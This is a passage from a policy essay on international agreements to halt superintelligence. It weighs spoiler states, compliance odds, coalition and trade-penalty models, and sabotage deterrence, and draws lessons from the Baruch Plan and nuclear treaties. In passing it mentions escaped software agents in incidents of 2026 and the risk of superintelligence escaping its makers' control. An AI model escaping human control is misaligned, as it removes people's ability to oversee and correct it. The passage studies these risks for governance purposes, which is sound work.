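Stedman also thought that spoilers exist only once there is a peace to spoil. By that standard no government is yet spoiling an AI treaty, because there isn't one. The wider sense, in which a refusal to join counts, is more useful for judging a proposal in advance, but it makes the word easier to abuse. Newman and Richmond (2006), in *Peace Building and Spoilers*, warn that parties called spoilers may have rational objections to the terms, and may want to make the settlement fairer rather than destroy it. They add that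 peace processes imposed by outsiders can encourage spoiling.

Which state is the spoiler therefore depends on who proposes the agreement. If Beijing proposed a treaty that gave every country equal access to advanced chips, Washington would probably refuse. In AI, a leading power is the most dangerous spoiler because its refusal leaves the most capable companies outside the rules.

### Five kinds of spoiler

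Stedman distinguished spoilers inside an agreement, who tend to work by stealth, from those outside it, who often attack it openly. Dividing spoilers further is helpful for treaties between states.

| Kind | What it does | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout | Never joins | Better terms, payments or trade penalties |
| Secret cheat | Joins, then breaks the rules in hiding | Inspections, intelligence and informants |
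| Withdrawing state | Complies until leaving pays | Long notice, and giving up equipment before leaving |
| Free rider | Enjoys other states' restraint and contributes nothing | Benefits that only members receive |
| Host | Lets others do forbidden work on its territory | Help with policing, then sanctions |

One government can be several kinds of spoiler in turn. Japan broke the 1922 naval limits in secret, then gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving the treaty. Free riders are the least worrying for a ban. If a country builds nothing but won't pay for inspectors, the ban loses some funding but can still succeed.

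Hosts are more dangerous, and some of them are unable to stop the illegal activity on their territory. The campaign against smallpox had to eliminate the disease in every country, and some countries lacked the means to do so until others helped them. A small state might similarly be willing to close an illegal data centre but have nobody qualified to find it.

Large states can have the same problem internally. When China tried to reduce air pollution after 2013, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect local industry, until the central government sent inspection teams that bypassed the local officials. A provincial government might shelter a promising AI company in the same way. China would then break a treaty that its central government meant to keep, and the United States might doubt that the breach was unintentional.

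### Whether one is enough

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described two kinds of public good that help to answer whether one refusal defeats an agreement. With a weakest-link good, everyone's protection is only as good as the worst contribution. If each family on a low island maintains a stretch of the sea wall, the lowest stretch determines whether everyone floods. With a best-shot good, only the best contribution counts. If several countries try to deflect an asteroid, one success saves them all. For most goods that economists discuss, the contributions simply add up, as cuts in carbon emissions do.

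A world without superintelligence is a weakest-link good. If nineteen capable states hold back and the twentieth doesn't, superintelligence may still be built. A technical method for controlling such a system would be closer to a best-shot good, since one laboratory could discover and publish it, though someone would still have to persuade other developers to use it. The benefits of accident reporting mostly add up across members, so it would still be useful with one missing.

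People who make the spoiler objection tend to leave out a more hopeful implication of Hirshleifer's theory. An islander who neglects his own stretch of wall floods his own house, so he can't free ride on the others. Hirshleifer showed that people should therefore shirk less when the good is of the weakest-link kind, and most when it is best-shot. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this prediction by having people choose their contributions one after another, and the results strongly confirmed it.

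A government that feared superintelligence would be in the islander's position, because breaking the ban would expose it to the danger the ban was meant to prevent. This supports the ambitious side's reply that frightened states would want to comply. But everyone on the island agrees that floods are bad, whereas a government might expect superintelligence to make it rich and safe. The theory gives no reason to expect restraint from such a government.

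The chance that every capable state complies with an agreement falls as the number of such states grows. If each has a 95% chance of complying, independently of the others, the chance that all n comply is 0.95ⁿ.

| Capable states | All comply, at 95% each | All comply, at 99% each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 193 (every UN member) | 0.005% | 14% |

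The relevant number is how many states could build what the agreement forbids before others could respond. Most UN members couldn't build a frontier model if they tried, so the last row is the wrong one to use, though it is the calculation people seem to have in mind when they say that a global ban is hopeless.

The states' chances of complying, 95% each, are unlikely to be independent, and with twenty states this matters a great deal. If the same events would make all of them defect together, the chance that all comply could be as high as 95%. If defections never coincided, so that there was always exactly one defector, it would be zero. With two states the range is only from 90% to 95%, so a forecast for a small group depends much less on an assumption about correlation that nobody can check.

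Defection becomes more likely the longer an agreement lasts, just as it does with more members. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes a halt that might have to last for decades. If two states each had a 98% chance of complying in any given year, the chance that both were still complying after twenty years would be 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. With five states it would be 13%. These figures assume a constant risk of defection, which may be too pessimistic, since inspectors gain experience and governments can get used to a rule. Even so, a yearly risk that is acceptable for a three-year halt may be too high for a thirty-year one.

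### How long the number stays small

Probably only two states, or slightly more on a generous count, have companies that could train a frontier model today. The main reason is that only a few countries make the necessary chips, and the rest have to buy them. Ansari quotes another researcher who calls the American controls on chip exports "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime". But those controls also give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, which would in time give other countries a second supplier.

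Better methods also lower the barrier, perhaps faster than the threefold annual gain the MIRI draft assumed. In December 2025 Aaron Scher, one of the draft's writers, published a rough analysis in which the compute needed to match an existing level of ability fell perhaps sixtyfold in a year. At that rate, a hundredfold fall would take less than 14 months instead of a little over four years.

The higher figure may not apply to a small, hidden project. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found in 2025 that most of the measured efficiency gain appears only at large scale, and that methods for small models had improved much more slowly. Catching up is also easier with a frontier model to learn from, and a halt would stop new ones from appearing. Restrictions on research should slow the discovery of better methods. Neither the halt nor the restrictions would help much against methods already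 published.

Openly released models narrow the gap further. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimated in October 2025 that the best downloadable models were on average about three months behind the best models of any kind. That was while the leaders were still advancing. If they stopped, everyone else could keep improving until they reached the same level. A halt would therefore tend to increase the number of states one step away from breaking it, even if all of them complied.

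A fixed compute limit weakens with time because the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. The limit is a proxy for how dangerous a model will be, which inspectors can't measure directly. The MIRI draft allows governments to revise its limits, but lowering one means forbidding what was legal the year before and covering more companies, more countries and smaller clusters that are harder to find.

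Ordinary regulation pushes the compute threshold in the opposite direction, upward. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. As Ansari reports, the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, and one group of researchers wants the EU to raise its threshold to 10²⁶. A higher threshold makes sense if the aim is to supervise the leading developers. But a ban has to prevent people from secretly building the most capable model they can, so its threshold needs to fall. If governments built their inspectorate around a European-style threshold, inspectors might miss these secret models.

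If the number of capable states rose from two to five and then to twenty, the chance of universal compliance in the earlier table would fall from 90% to 77% and then to 36%. This decline gives people who want a ban good reason to want it soon, but it is also an argument against any ban that has no plan for what happens after more states become capable.

### Whether the others can buy its cooperation

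Economists have studied this mostly through environmental treaties. In 1994 Scott Barrett asked which agreements would be self-enforcing, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. He was pessimistic, and a simple case of his model shows why.

Suppose there are 20 identical countries. Each unit of pollution that a country cuts is worth 1 to every country, including itself, and cutting q units costs it q²/2. A country acting alone cuts one unit, because cutting more would cost it more than it gained. Members of an agreement take each other's benefits into account, so each of the k members cuts k units. The total cut is k² + (20 − k), and a member's payoff is that total minus k²/2.

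| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 19.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 21.5 |
| 3 | 21.5 | 25.5 |
| 4 | 24 | 31.5 |
| 19 | 181.5 | 361.5 |
| 20 | 200 | – |

If all 20 countries join the agreement, each gets 200, about ten times what it would get with no agreement. But any one of them could leave and get 361.5 while the other 19 kept cutting. Countries would keep leaving until three members were left. A fourth country would get 24 by joining them and 25.5 by staying out. In this case, the stable number of members is three no matter how many countries there are.

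Barrett also found, more generally, that a self-enforcing agreement can attract many members when they gain little from it, but only a few when they could gain a lot. Downs and colleagues suspected a similar trade-off between depth and breadth. No world government can stop states from leaving an agreement, and Barrett (1999) later described such decentralization as "fatal to the collective good" when states face a prisoner's dilemma only once.

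The model assumes that contributions add up, so a country that leaves the agreement can still collect the 361.5. In a weakest-link agreement such as a ban on superintelligence, a country that leaves to build it ends the ban's benefits for everyone, including itself. Barrett's result is therefore a serious warning about the supporting parts of an AI regime, such as paying for inspectors or funding shared safety research. It is less informative about whether a capable state would break the central prohibition, because that depends on what the state thinks it would gain by winning the race to superintelligence.

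Members can also change the payoffs by penalising outsiders. In 2015 William Nordhaus modelled a "climate club" whose members agreed on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Without penalties, the only stable groups did almost nothing about emissions, but with fairly small tariffs a large group became stable and cut emissions deeply. Small tariffs were less able to hold the club together when the minimum carbon price was higher.

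The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the best real example. It barred members from trading those chemicals with countries that stayed out. Each new member shrank the market left to non-members, which made staying out less attractive. In 1990 the richer members also set up a fund to help poorer ones switch to substitutes, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every UN member eventually ratified.

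The treaty also got stricter. It began by requiring developed countries to halve their use of the main chemicals, and revisions in 1990 and 1992 turned this into a nearly complete phase-out, first by 2000 and then by 1996. A modest agreement had drawn in the holdouts and then become a demanding one, as supporters of partial measures hope, although Downs and colleagues were right that the original treaty required less than it seemed to. Chemical companies had found substitutes they could sell, which helped a great deal. Nobody has a substitute for superintelligence to offer a government that wants it, though access to existing AI might satisfy one that mainly wants medicines and economic growth.

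Trager and colleagues apply the same approach to AI by proposing trade penalties for uncertified countries. They add inducements, including shared access to safe AI and an international body that would monitor companies on behalf of poorer states, so that joining places little burden on them. They also think the option of starting with a small group might make a wider agreement easier to reach.

Trade restrictions are hard to enforce when customs officers can't recognise the restricted goods. Officers can test a refrigerator for a forbidden chemical. The members of the Montreal Protocol also considered restricting goods that were made with the chemicals but no longer contained them, such as electronic circuits cleaned with a solvent, and decided in 1993 that this wasn't feasible. Trager and colleagues want to exclude goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, but inspecting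 a shoe doesn't reveal which model planned the delivery of its leather. Penalties on AI services and chips would be much easier to enforce than penalties on every product whose supply chain used AI.

Trade penalties also work best against countries smaller than the group that imposes them. A group that included the United States, China and the main chip producers could make refusal very expensive for almost any other country. It is hard to imagine other countries doing the same to the United States. Washington has already used much of its leverage over China, since it can't threaten to withhold chips it is already withholding. It could offer to sell them again in return for inspections, but it would have to give up an advantage before it knew whether Beijing would comply. Each government would be most likely to agree in return for the other's restraint, and money can't replace that.

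### Whether the others can stop it

*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025, argues that rivals can restrain each other by threatening sabotage. If one state sought dominance through AI, others would disable its project before it succeeded, through measures ranging from covert interference with training runs to open cyberattacks on data centres and, at the extreme, missile strikes. Knowing this, each state should hold back. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes the position of the great powers. They want governments to make it more stable by clarifying which actions would provoke which responses and by building large data centres far from cities.

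The analogy is weakest on timing. Nuclear retaliation responds to an attack that everyone can see, but sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds. It therefore relies on an intelligence estimate of how close the rival is, and even developers can't always predict what their next model will be able to do. A government that feared sabotage would also have reason to bury, scatter or conceal its data centres, which would make any later agreement harder to verify.

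A strike could also escalate. An attack on a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would hit the territory of a nuclear power, and a cyberattack on the data centre's electricity supply could look like the start of a war. Suppose a government counts a rival's superintelligence as a loss of 100 and a major war as a loss of 500, and thinks a strike has a 10% chance of causing the war. The strike then carries an expected loss of 50. If it is certain to destroy the project, it is worth doing only when the government is more than 50% sure that the project would otherwise succeed. If it has only an even chance of destroying the project, its expected benefit would just equal its expected loss even if the government were completely sure that the project would otherwise succeed.

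A government that thought a rival's superintelligence would be as bad as the war (a loss of 500) would strike whenever its confidence exceeded 10%, if it expected the strike to work. The threat is therefore most credible from a government that is very afraid of the technology. Such a government is also the most likely to keep a treaty. Mutual sabotage might give two frightened governments time to negotiate, but it would probably do less to restrain a rival that thought the threat was a bluff.

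The MIRI draft assumes that if the United States and China were both very worried about superintelligence, a coalition they led could bring every other potential developer, including smaller states, into the agreement or suppress its work. That seems plausible while large clusters are hard to hide and new chips come from factories the coalition can watch. It becomes less plausible as forbidden projects get smaller, and the approach is not meant to stop the United States or China themselves.

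### A secret cheat and some open holdouts

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing, the Soviet government secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when scientists defected, beginning in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged it in 1992.

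If the purpose of the Biological Weapons Convention was a world without biological weapons, Soviet cheating alone defeated it. But the treaty stayed in force, and the United States did not restart the programme it had given up in 1969. The United States had nuclear weapons and little military need for biological ones, so a Soviet lead in anthrax gave Moscow no decisive advantage. A secret lead in superintelligence might be decisive, and the side that kept the agreement might not be able to withstand it. The case supports the view that a ban without verification encourages cheating, even by a state that helped to write it.

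The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty failed publicly. It can come into force only after 44 named states have all ratified it. These states had nuclear power or research reactors when diplomats negotiated the treaty. India objected to the text in 1996, including this rule, and refused to sign. The United States signed, but the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. China signed but has not ratified it. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, which left nine of the 44 required ratifications missing.

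The entry rule created many of these potential spoilers. If each of the 44 states independently had a 95% chance of ratifying, there was a 10% chance that all of them would. A rule that required any 40 of them would have had a 93% chance of being met. The Montreal Protocol needed only 11 countries, as long as they accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals. A test ban without the United States or Russia would have been worth much less, so the negotiators had a reason to require certain states, but less reason to require all 44.

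Yet the ban has worked better than its legal status suggests. India and Pakistan held tests in 1998, and North Korea held six between 2006 and 2017, but the other nuclear powers went without explosive tests for decades. More than 300 monitoring stations operate although the treaty isn't in force, and they detected the North Korean explosions. The holdouts have kept the treaty from taking effect and so prevented on-site inspections, which require it to be in force. Most of the restraint survived because the main powers had already tested enough to be confident in their weapons, whereas AI developers are unlikely to feel that they have done enough training.

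### Which designs the objection defeats

The spoiler objection is strongest against a long halt on superintelligence. One capable defector would be enough to defeat the halt, and if that defector were the United States or China, nobody could stop it at an acceptable risk. Such a halt therefore depends on both governments fearing the technology more than they fear each other. If they did, the remaining holdouts would for now be few and weak enough to pay or pressure. That will be true only while chips are scarce and training runs are large, so the objection gets stronger the longer the two governments wait. It is weaker against a short halt, or one used to develop better ways of checking compliance, than against a halt that has to hold for thirty years.

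Certification can survive a holdout, since members could still protect their own markets and supervise their own companies. It would have trouble with a holdout as large as the United States, because many members would be unwilling to refuse American AI services. The joint project that Forethought proposes requires American consent but allows for China's absence. Whether China would then be a spoiler depends on the project's aim. If the aim is to keep a lead, the project may stay ahead of a Chinese rival, but such a rival could defeat the aim of ensuring that nobody builds superintelligence carelessly.

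An emergency line between Washington and Beijing needs both governments, so either can end it by not answering, but neither would then be much worse off than before the line existed. The objection that one refusal defeats an agreement is also weak for accident reports, shared tests and research on verification, because a few governments can begin these without the rest.

If a treaty needs universal restraint, it should take effect once it is ratified by the states that could defeat it on the day it begins. At present those are only the United States and China, and others could be added as they become capable. Requiring twenty states to ratify would give a veto to eighteen governments whose restraint the treaty does not yet need.

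## One grand design or partial steps: the nuclear record

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, offered to give them up to an international authority. The offer failed, and over the next two decades governments agreed to several smaller measures instead. People who favour expediency cite the failure as evidence that grand designs fail to win agreement, while those who favour ambition point to the tens of thousands of warheads that the smaller measures did not prevent.

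### The plan and its rejection

Scientists worried about an arms race before anyone had used the bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged President Roosevelt in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks on controlling it. His appeal mainly made Roosevelt wonder whether Bohr was a security risk. That September, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. After Hiroshima, the idea of international control spread quickly, and in December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

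The State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, one of its senior officials, to prepare the American position. Most of the committee's report was written by a panel led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the panel's main technical expert. The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 held that inspection alone would not work, so it proposed taking the dangerous work away from countries. An Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. Countries could still operate power stations under licence.

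The authority would also do its own research, including on weapons. Summerscales (2026), in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, explains that a body which only enforced rules would not have known enough to recognise new threats. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that nobody could seize them all if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in the last stage, and the report set no date for ending their production.

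President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because conservatives in Congress would accept him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report and changed its terms. He wanted swift and certain punishment for violators, possibly including atomic attack. He also wanted the permanent members of the Security Council to lose their veto in atomic matters, and he required an initial survey of Soviet resources before the United States gave up anything comparable. Five days after he spoke, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko answered with a plan that put disarmament first.

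| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous work | The authority owns and runs all of it, including mines | The authority controls the most dangerous work; private companies mine and refine | States promise not to make or use atomic weapons |
| Violations | Openness and cooperation, with no fixed punishment | Swift punishment that no state can veto | Each state's own laws; the veto stays |
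| American bombs | Handed over in the last stage | Given up once controls are working | Destroyed within three months |

At the end of December 1946 the commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for a US House committee, follows the talks through nearly three more years. The Security Council sent the problem back to the commission in March 1947, and in May 1948 the commission admitted it had reached a stalemate. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, about a year after the earliest date Bush and Conant had thought possible, and the talks stopped that November.

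### Why it failed

Oppenheimer blamed the terms, calling the Baruch Plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made a similar criticism at the time. He said that Moscow's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its technical progress and of its uranium, and that the plan required it to give up both before Washington decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have learned a great deal and then withdrawn with little loss.

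The formal veto mattered less than Baruch thought, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond, even by going to war, however the Security Council voted. But he had told the American public that removing the veto was essential, which made that demand hard to trade away. Wu also criticises the Americans for relying too heavily on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviets needed.

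Better terms would probably not have won Stalin's agreement. According to the historians whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, Stalin was fully committed to a Soviet bomb after August 1945, did not much fear an arms race, and opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his either. It is therefore hard to tell how much Stalin's refusal reflected a fixed ambition and how much it reflected what he expected Truman to do. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that historians have written much less about Soviet policy than about American policy.

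Secrecy made both governments more suspicious. Many Americans believed in a single "atomic secret" that would let the Soviets build a bomb, so sharing information looked like giving the bomb away. Scientists replied that the basic science was already public and that the hard part was building the industry, but few people listened. Meanwhile, Soviet spies were sending reports from inside the project, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation of the American government's own published official account. Secrecy therefore delayed the Soviets less than its defenders expected. More openness might not have saved the plan, however, since inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown the Americans which Soviet sites to bomb.

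The timing was also bad. In February and March 1946, the public learned of a Soviet spy ring, Soviet troops stayed in Iran past an agreed deadline, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. Bohr had wanted an offer made in 1944, when the Soviet Union was still a wartime ally. But Stalin already knew about the project from his spies, and an American president would have been bargaining over a weapon that nobody knew would work. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that a better-run negotiation would have succeeded. They think success would have required a much larger change, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or equal military strength on both sides.

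Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Baruch Plan's failure had several causes, each enough to produce it. That seems right, and it makes the plan weaker evidence against grand designs than people often assume. Neither leading state wanted a treaty on terms the other could accept, so a treaty would have failed whether it was modest or ambitious.

The episode also offers some encouragement to those who favor ambitious designs. Within a year of Hiroshima, a scheme more intrusive than anything in the United Nations Charter had become the official policy of the world's strongest country. Zaidi and Dafoe credit fear of the bomb, the shock of the war, the wider effort to build new institutions, and the prestige of the scientists. But the support was shallow. Baruch's team lost interest once Moscow refused their terms, and by mid-1946 the administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda. A crisis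 can evidently lead a government to propose a strong design without making anyone willing to bargain over it.

Even if both governments had agreed, the scheme would have had technical problems. The Acheson-Lilienthal report assumed that uranium was scarce and that the authority could "denature" nuclear fuel so that nobody could use it in a bomb. Denaturing proved impossible, and by the 1950s prospectors had found far more uranium than expected, which made controlling every mine unworkable. The MIRI draft treaty similarly relies on AI chips being scarce.

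### The smaller agreements

In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to share civilian nuclear technology with countries that promised not to make weapons. His programme, Atoms for Peace, led to the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957. The agency inspects nuclear material but does not own mines or run plants, and Summerscales describes it as a weaker version of the authority planned in 1946. Sharing the technology also helped some countries towards a bomb. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States.

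The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, points out that the treaty left out underground tests because nobody could reliably detect them from a distance. For a complete ban, Washington wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and Moscow offered three, so they settled for a partial ban that needed no inspections. Radioactive fallout dropped sharply, but both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. France and China did not sign, and China kept testing in the open air until 1980.

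The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a bargain between countries with nuclear weapons and countries without them. The five that had tested a weapon before 1967 promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections, and in return they kept access to civilian nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

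The Non-Proliferation Treaty survived these refusals because each country that forgoes nuclear weapons generally makes the world safer, even if others do not. A world with nine nuclear powers is more dangerous than one with five, but much safer than one with thirty. A ban on superintelligence could not survive four exceptions in the same way.

Supporters of partial measures can point to the many countries that never built a bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. By 1980 only six had tested one, though Israel had probably built some, and by the early 2020s nine countries had them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty surely deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much. Kennedy's figure was not a careful forecast, and many of the countries he had in mind could rely on American protection. Washington also pressed allies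 such as West Germany and South Korea not to build nuclear weapons. The treaty made this a legal obligation and provided inspectors to check that countries complied.

Supporters of ambitious policy can point to the number of nuclear weapons. The world had fewer than 20 in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959. The total passed 50,000 in the following decades and kept growing until the mid-1980s, long after the superpowers had promised to negotiate towards disarmament. No agreement before 1972 limited how many missiles they could have. Deterrence and luck may have done more than any treaty to prevent nuclear war since 1945.

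The later measures borrowed from the 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal report. They mainly control materials rather than knowledge, and they depend on international inspectors. But governments kept the parts that constrained the great powers least. The IAEA's compulsory inspections apply to countries without the bomb, whereas the original plan would have required the United States, then the only country with the bomb, to give it up. A partial regime for AI could likewise place firm duties on countries with no frontier companies and leave the United States and China to supervise themselves.

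### Whether small steps lead to larger ones

A modest agreement may lead to a stronger one, or it may take its place. The hopeful view relies partly on trust. If two governments exchange concessions in ten equal stages, and each can stop when the other cheats, a cheat gains only a tenth of what it could gain if the whole exchange happened at once. After several stages, each side has also seen the other keep its word. This works best when the concessions divide evenly. In 1946 they did not, because the United States would have kept its last few bombs until the final stage, and those were worth far more than the first few it would have given up.

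Small agreements also build technical capacity. The IAEA had existed for eleven years when diplomats finished the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they could require inspections without creating an inspectorate. In the mid-1960s the physicist Bob Keepin, who had worked at the agency, started a programme at Los Alamos to build instruments that measure nuclear material without damaging it. Summerscales says that all IAEA inspectors still train there.

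An existing institution can also improve after it fails. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, had hidden a weapons programme while they visited only the sites it had declared. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a stronger model agreement that gives inspectors much wider access, though countries may choose whether to accept it. Habit probably also helped the treaty last. It originally had a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

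The pessimistic view is that a small agreement relieves the pressure for a larger one. The partial test ban of 1963 is the best nuclear example. Fallout had frightened parents all over the world, and once the treaty reduced it, the campaign against testing lost much of its public support. In the preamble, the parties promised to seek an end to all tests, but governments took 33 more years to produce a comprehensive treaty, which is still not in force. To win Senate votes for the partial ban, Kennedy's administration also promised the military a vigorous programme of underground tests.

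A complete ban may not have been available in 1963. The difference between three inspections and seven looks small, but many senators opposed even the partial treaty. If the alternative was no agreement, the partial ban did not displace a complete one.

Governments and campaigners also have limited capacity. According to the historian Barton Bernstein, whom Zaidi and Dafoe quote, American scientists in 1946 put far more energy into winning civilian control of atomic energy at home than into studying the plans for international control. They won the domestic fight but gave the international plan less scrutiny than it needed, even though they were the people best able to notice that fuel could not be denatured.

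In an earlier example, a strong AI treaty was worth 100 units and a modest agreement 5. Assuming these benefits can be added together, the modest agreement does more harm than good only if it lowers the chance of the strong treaty by more than five percentage points. That is impossible if the strong treaty had only a 3% chance. People who fear that modest agreements will crowd out a strong treaty must therefore think that the strong treaty is fairly likely, or that it is worth far more than twenty times as much. If it were worth 1,000 units, lowering its chance by half a percentage point would cancel the modest agreement's benefit.

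The nuclear cases suggest, tentatively, that a partial measure is more likely to lead to a stronger agreement if it builds something that agreement would need and leaves the original danger visible. The IAEA trained inspectors without making the bomb less frightening. The test ban, by contrast, removed the most visible harm and created no inspectorate. The Montreal Protocol grew stronger for a different reason, since chemical companies had found substitutes to sell. With so few cases, one more could easily contradict this pattern.

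Broader research on treaties is discouraging. In 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues at the Global Strategy Lab, a Canadian research group, published a review titled *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. In an account for Democracy Without Borders, Hoffman says the work took ten years. The team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified the effects of treaties. They then statistically combined the results of the 82 better studies.

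Only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what their makers intended. In other fields, such as the environment and human rights, enforcement was the only feature negotiators controlled that showed potential to improve results. Treaties that worked seemed to do so by changing what governments regarded as normal behaviour, rather than through slow legal processes.

The finding on enforcement fits the argument of Downs and colleagues that deep agreements need punishments, and it counts against the hope that a weak AI treaty would work merely because it existed. The finding on normal behaviour is more favourable to partial measures, because even a modest agreement can change what officials expect of each other. The success of trade treaties may also be relevant, because a country that breaks one can lose the access it joined to get. Trager and colleagues want their AI certificates to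 work the same way.

The review is much less useful for deciding between one grand design and a series of steps. Studies of individual treaties measure what each one achieved, not whether a weak treaty in one decade made a strong one possible in the next. An average across human rights and environmental treaties is also weak evidence of how an agreement meant to prevent a single catastrophe would perform. Such an agreement could fail only once, and until then it would be hard to tell whether it was working or had never been needed.

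### Limits of the nuclear analogy

Zaidi and Dafoe chose the nuclear case because it is a rare example of great powers seriously discussing how to avoid an arms race in a new technology. They also list many ways in which AI differs, most of which make it harder to control. Private companies develop most AI, whereas governments owned the early nuclear programmes. AI is already used throughout the economy, while the commercial value of nuclear energy was uncertain in the 1940s. A training run is harder to detect from abroad than a nuclear test. Once a country has enough bombs to retaliate after an attack, more bombs add little to its power, and nobody has identified a similar point for AI.

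AI's danger is also less obvious. Everyone could see what had happened to Hiroshima, while a serious AI accident may sound fanciful until it occurs. The AI incidents of 2026 have made the danger a little more obvious, but the public can ignore escaped software agents much more easily than a destroyed city.

Some differences from the nuclear case may help. In 2021 Zaidi and Dafoe thought that the great powers knew more about each other than Washington and Moscow had in 1946, and that their interests conflicted less. The claim about knowledge is probably still true, but the claim about interests looks less secure now that both governments treat AI as a contest. Zaidi and Dafoe also described AI as more public and international than nuclear technology. That remains true of many models, though the leading companies now guard their best methods.

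Partial measures are also riskier for AI than they were for nuclear weapons. Somebody has to decide to use a bomb, and the fear of retaliation discouraged that decision even when treaties failed to stop the arms race. If superintelligence escaped its makers' control, there might be no such decision to discourage. People who don't expect AI to escape control can reasonably give this point less weight, but they should still worry about speed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came eleven years after the founding of the IAEA, and AI policymakers may not have that long.

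The Baruch Plan is also a single case, and a few different events might have changed its outcome. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore advise readers to learn from how officials reasoned and to put less weight on the result. American planners, for example, assumed that the Soviet Union lacked the uranium and the industry to build a bomb soon. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, compared the two countries to an automobile and an oxcart. That confidence made an arms race look easy to win and an agreement less urgent. Officials who expect to keep a comfortable lead in AI may want to check whether the evidence supports that expectation.

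### Stepwise plans for AI

In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment predicted that overlapping institutions would govern AI. They would form a "regime complex" with no single body in charge, like the one for climate change. Each institution could specialise in one task, such as explaining the science or regulating military uses, and have members suited to that task.

Carnegie also warned that, with nobody in charge, the institutions may duplicate each other's work, leave gaps between them and make it harder to hold governments to account. States, especially adversaries, can also choose whichever forum suits them or set up rival ones. The prediction has held up fairly well. In 2026 governments and companies produced a middle-power appeal, a voluntary accord in Washington and a US-China incident channel, with little to connect them. Overlapping institutions are better suited to problems that divide into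 parts than to preventing one dangerous system from existing anywhere, since a developer needs only one gap.

Political scientists call an arrangement "polycentric" when many independent centres make decisions and adjust to each other. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) proposes a roughly polycentric path. AI companies would begin with voluntary pledges and independent evaluation, middle powers would pool their resources, and binding rules and an international enforcement body would follow. The article reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model needs extra caution, but that they have no common benchmark. Agreeing on one would be a useful early step and would not need a treaty.

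The order of the later steps is a problem. The Korea Times calls for an immediate slowdown to allow time to build checks against secret development, independent tests of dangerous capabilities, and shared monitoring of incidents. But a slowdown between rivals would itself depend on checks against secret development, though a short one might be possible with just trust and existing intelligence. The middle powers could help with the tests, but they have little computing power to bargain with, since the United States holds about 75% of the world's AI capacity and China 15%.

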